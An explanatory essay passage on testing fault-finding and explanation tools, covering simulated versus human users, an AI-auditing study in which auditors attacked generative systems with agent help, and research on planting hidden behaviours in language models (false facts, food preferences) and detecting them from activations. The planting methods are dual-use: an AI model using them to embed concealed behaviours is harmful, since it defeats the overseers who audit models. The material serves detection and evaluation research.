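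Simulated users do not get tired, misread a graph or trust a chart because it looks professional. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* also concludes that they cannot yet replace people, because cognitive biases affect human decisions. Simulated users could not have revealed the misplaced confidence found in an experiment that Chen and Talwalkar (2023) describe in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* The experiment imitated matching research papers with reviewers. Most people who saw highlights from popular explanation methods thought they were helpful, but the highlights made their decisions worse.

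People may also trust the agents themselves too much. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 auditors tried to make generative AI systems misbehave, with and without help from AI agents. The average success rate of their attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with the agents' help. But the auditors often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with few changes, so an agent's mistake could easily end up in the final report.

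Models that replace human participants can also do worse than people. Casper and colleagues tried replacing their 1,000 participants with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but people were better at recognising the triggers. Although current models are much more capable, a weak agent's failure to use a readout still isn't enough reason to discard it.

### Screening with agents and confirming with people

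Chen and Talwalkar recommend narrowing down the options with cheap tests before running studies with real users. For tools that help people find faults, a designer could proceed as follows:

1. Run the tool on models with planted faults and check whether its output contains any sign of them. If it doesn't, improve or discard the readout.
2. Give capable agents the same search with and without the tool. Use several faults, planted in different ways, and include models without a planted fault.
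3. Watch a few operators use the remaining tools, and look for misread charts, ignored evidence and misplaced trust.
4. Run a controlled test with new operators and new faults, using the outcome measures and sample sizes planned for the intended users.

Agents are best at showing that a readout lacks useful information. They reveal much less about its layout, because an agent that receives a chart as a list of numbers gains nothing from a clearer axis. If a new version is meant to make the same information easier to read, the designer should skip the agents and test it with people.

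### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Planting a fault can leave traces that make it unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 language models with extra training on a narrow subject. They fed random web text to the versions of each model from before and after this training, then subtracted the earlier version's activations from the later version's. The average difference over the first five tokens was often enough to reveal the subject, even though the text was unrelated to it.

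One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When the researchers added the difference to its activations and asked for a joke, the answer turned into baking instructions. An AI investigator with these clues scored more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models at identifying the general subject of the training. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces, but sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well.

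Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, studied this problem more widely with 61 small models. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that different versions showed each behaviour about equally often, but tools that read or changed activations revealed it far more easily in some versions than in others.

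No training method consistently made the behaviour easiest to detect. But it was often harder to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's original training data instead of adding it afterwards, and usually much harder still when the model had learned it by imitating another model's answers. The models had only about one billion parameters, so the results may differ in larger ones. Still, these differences are a good reason to plant each fault in several ways, because a tool's success may depend on the training method.

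CHIVE points to another difference. A planted behaviour can put an idea unrelated to the prompt into the activations, so the investigator only has to notice that it doesn't belong. The behaviours in CHIVE instead depended on something already in the prompt, such as the names "max" and "min". A tool that is good at finding unrelated ideas may not help identify which part of a prompt caused an error.

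### What a test on natural faults needs

A test on natural faults needs a way to establish the right answer without the tool. CHIVE does this by changing the prompt and measuring the effect. Changing one reading given to the sepsis model would likewise show whether the score depends on it, but physicians would still have to decide whether that dependence is a fault.

The choice of faults also matters. CHIVE included only behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of answers. It also excluded claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and results that another agent could not reproduce. These rules made the answers more reliable, but they left out rare and complicated faults, which may be the ones operators most need a tool for.

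A hospital could test a tool by keeping old versions of its model and a record of every fault that staff later confirmed. Data scientists who had not seen the record could then search an old version for faults, some with the tool and some without it. They might find real faults that are missing from the record, so someone who doesn't know who used the tool should run an experiment to check each new report. The test would still favour faults that people had found without the tool. To include others, the hospital would have to keep adding faults that were discovered only after years of use.
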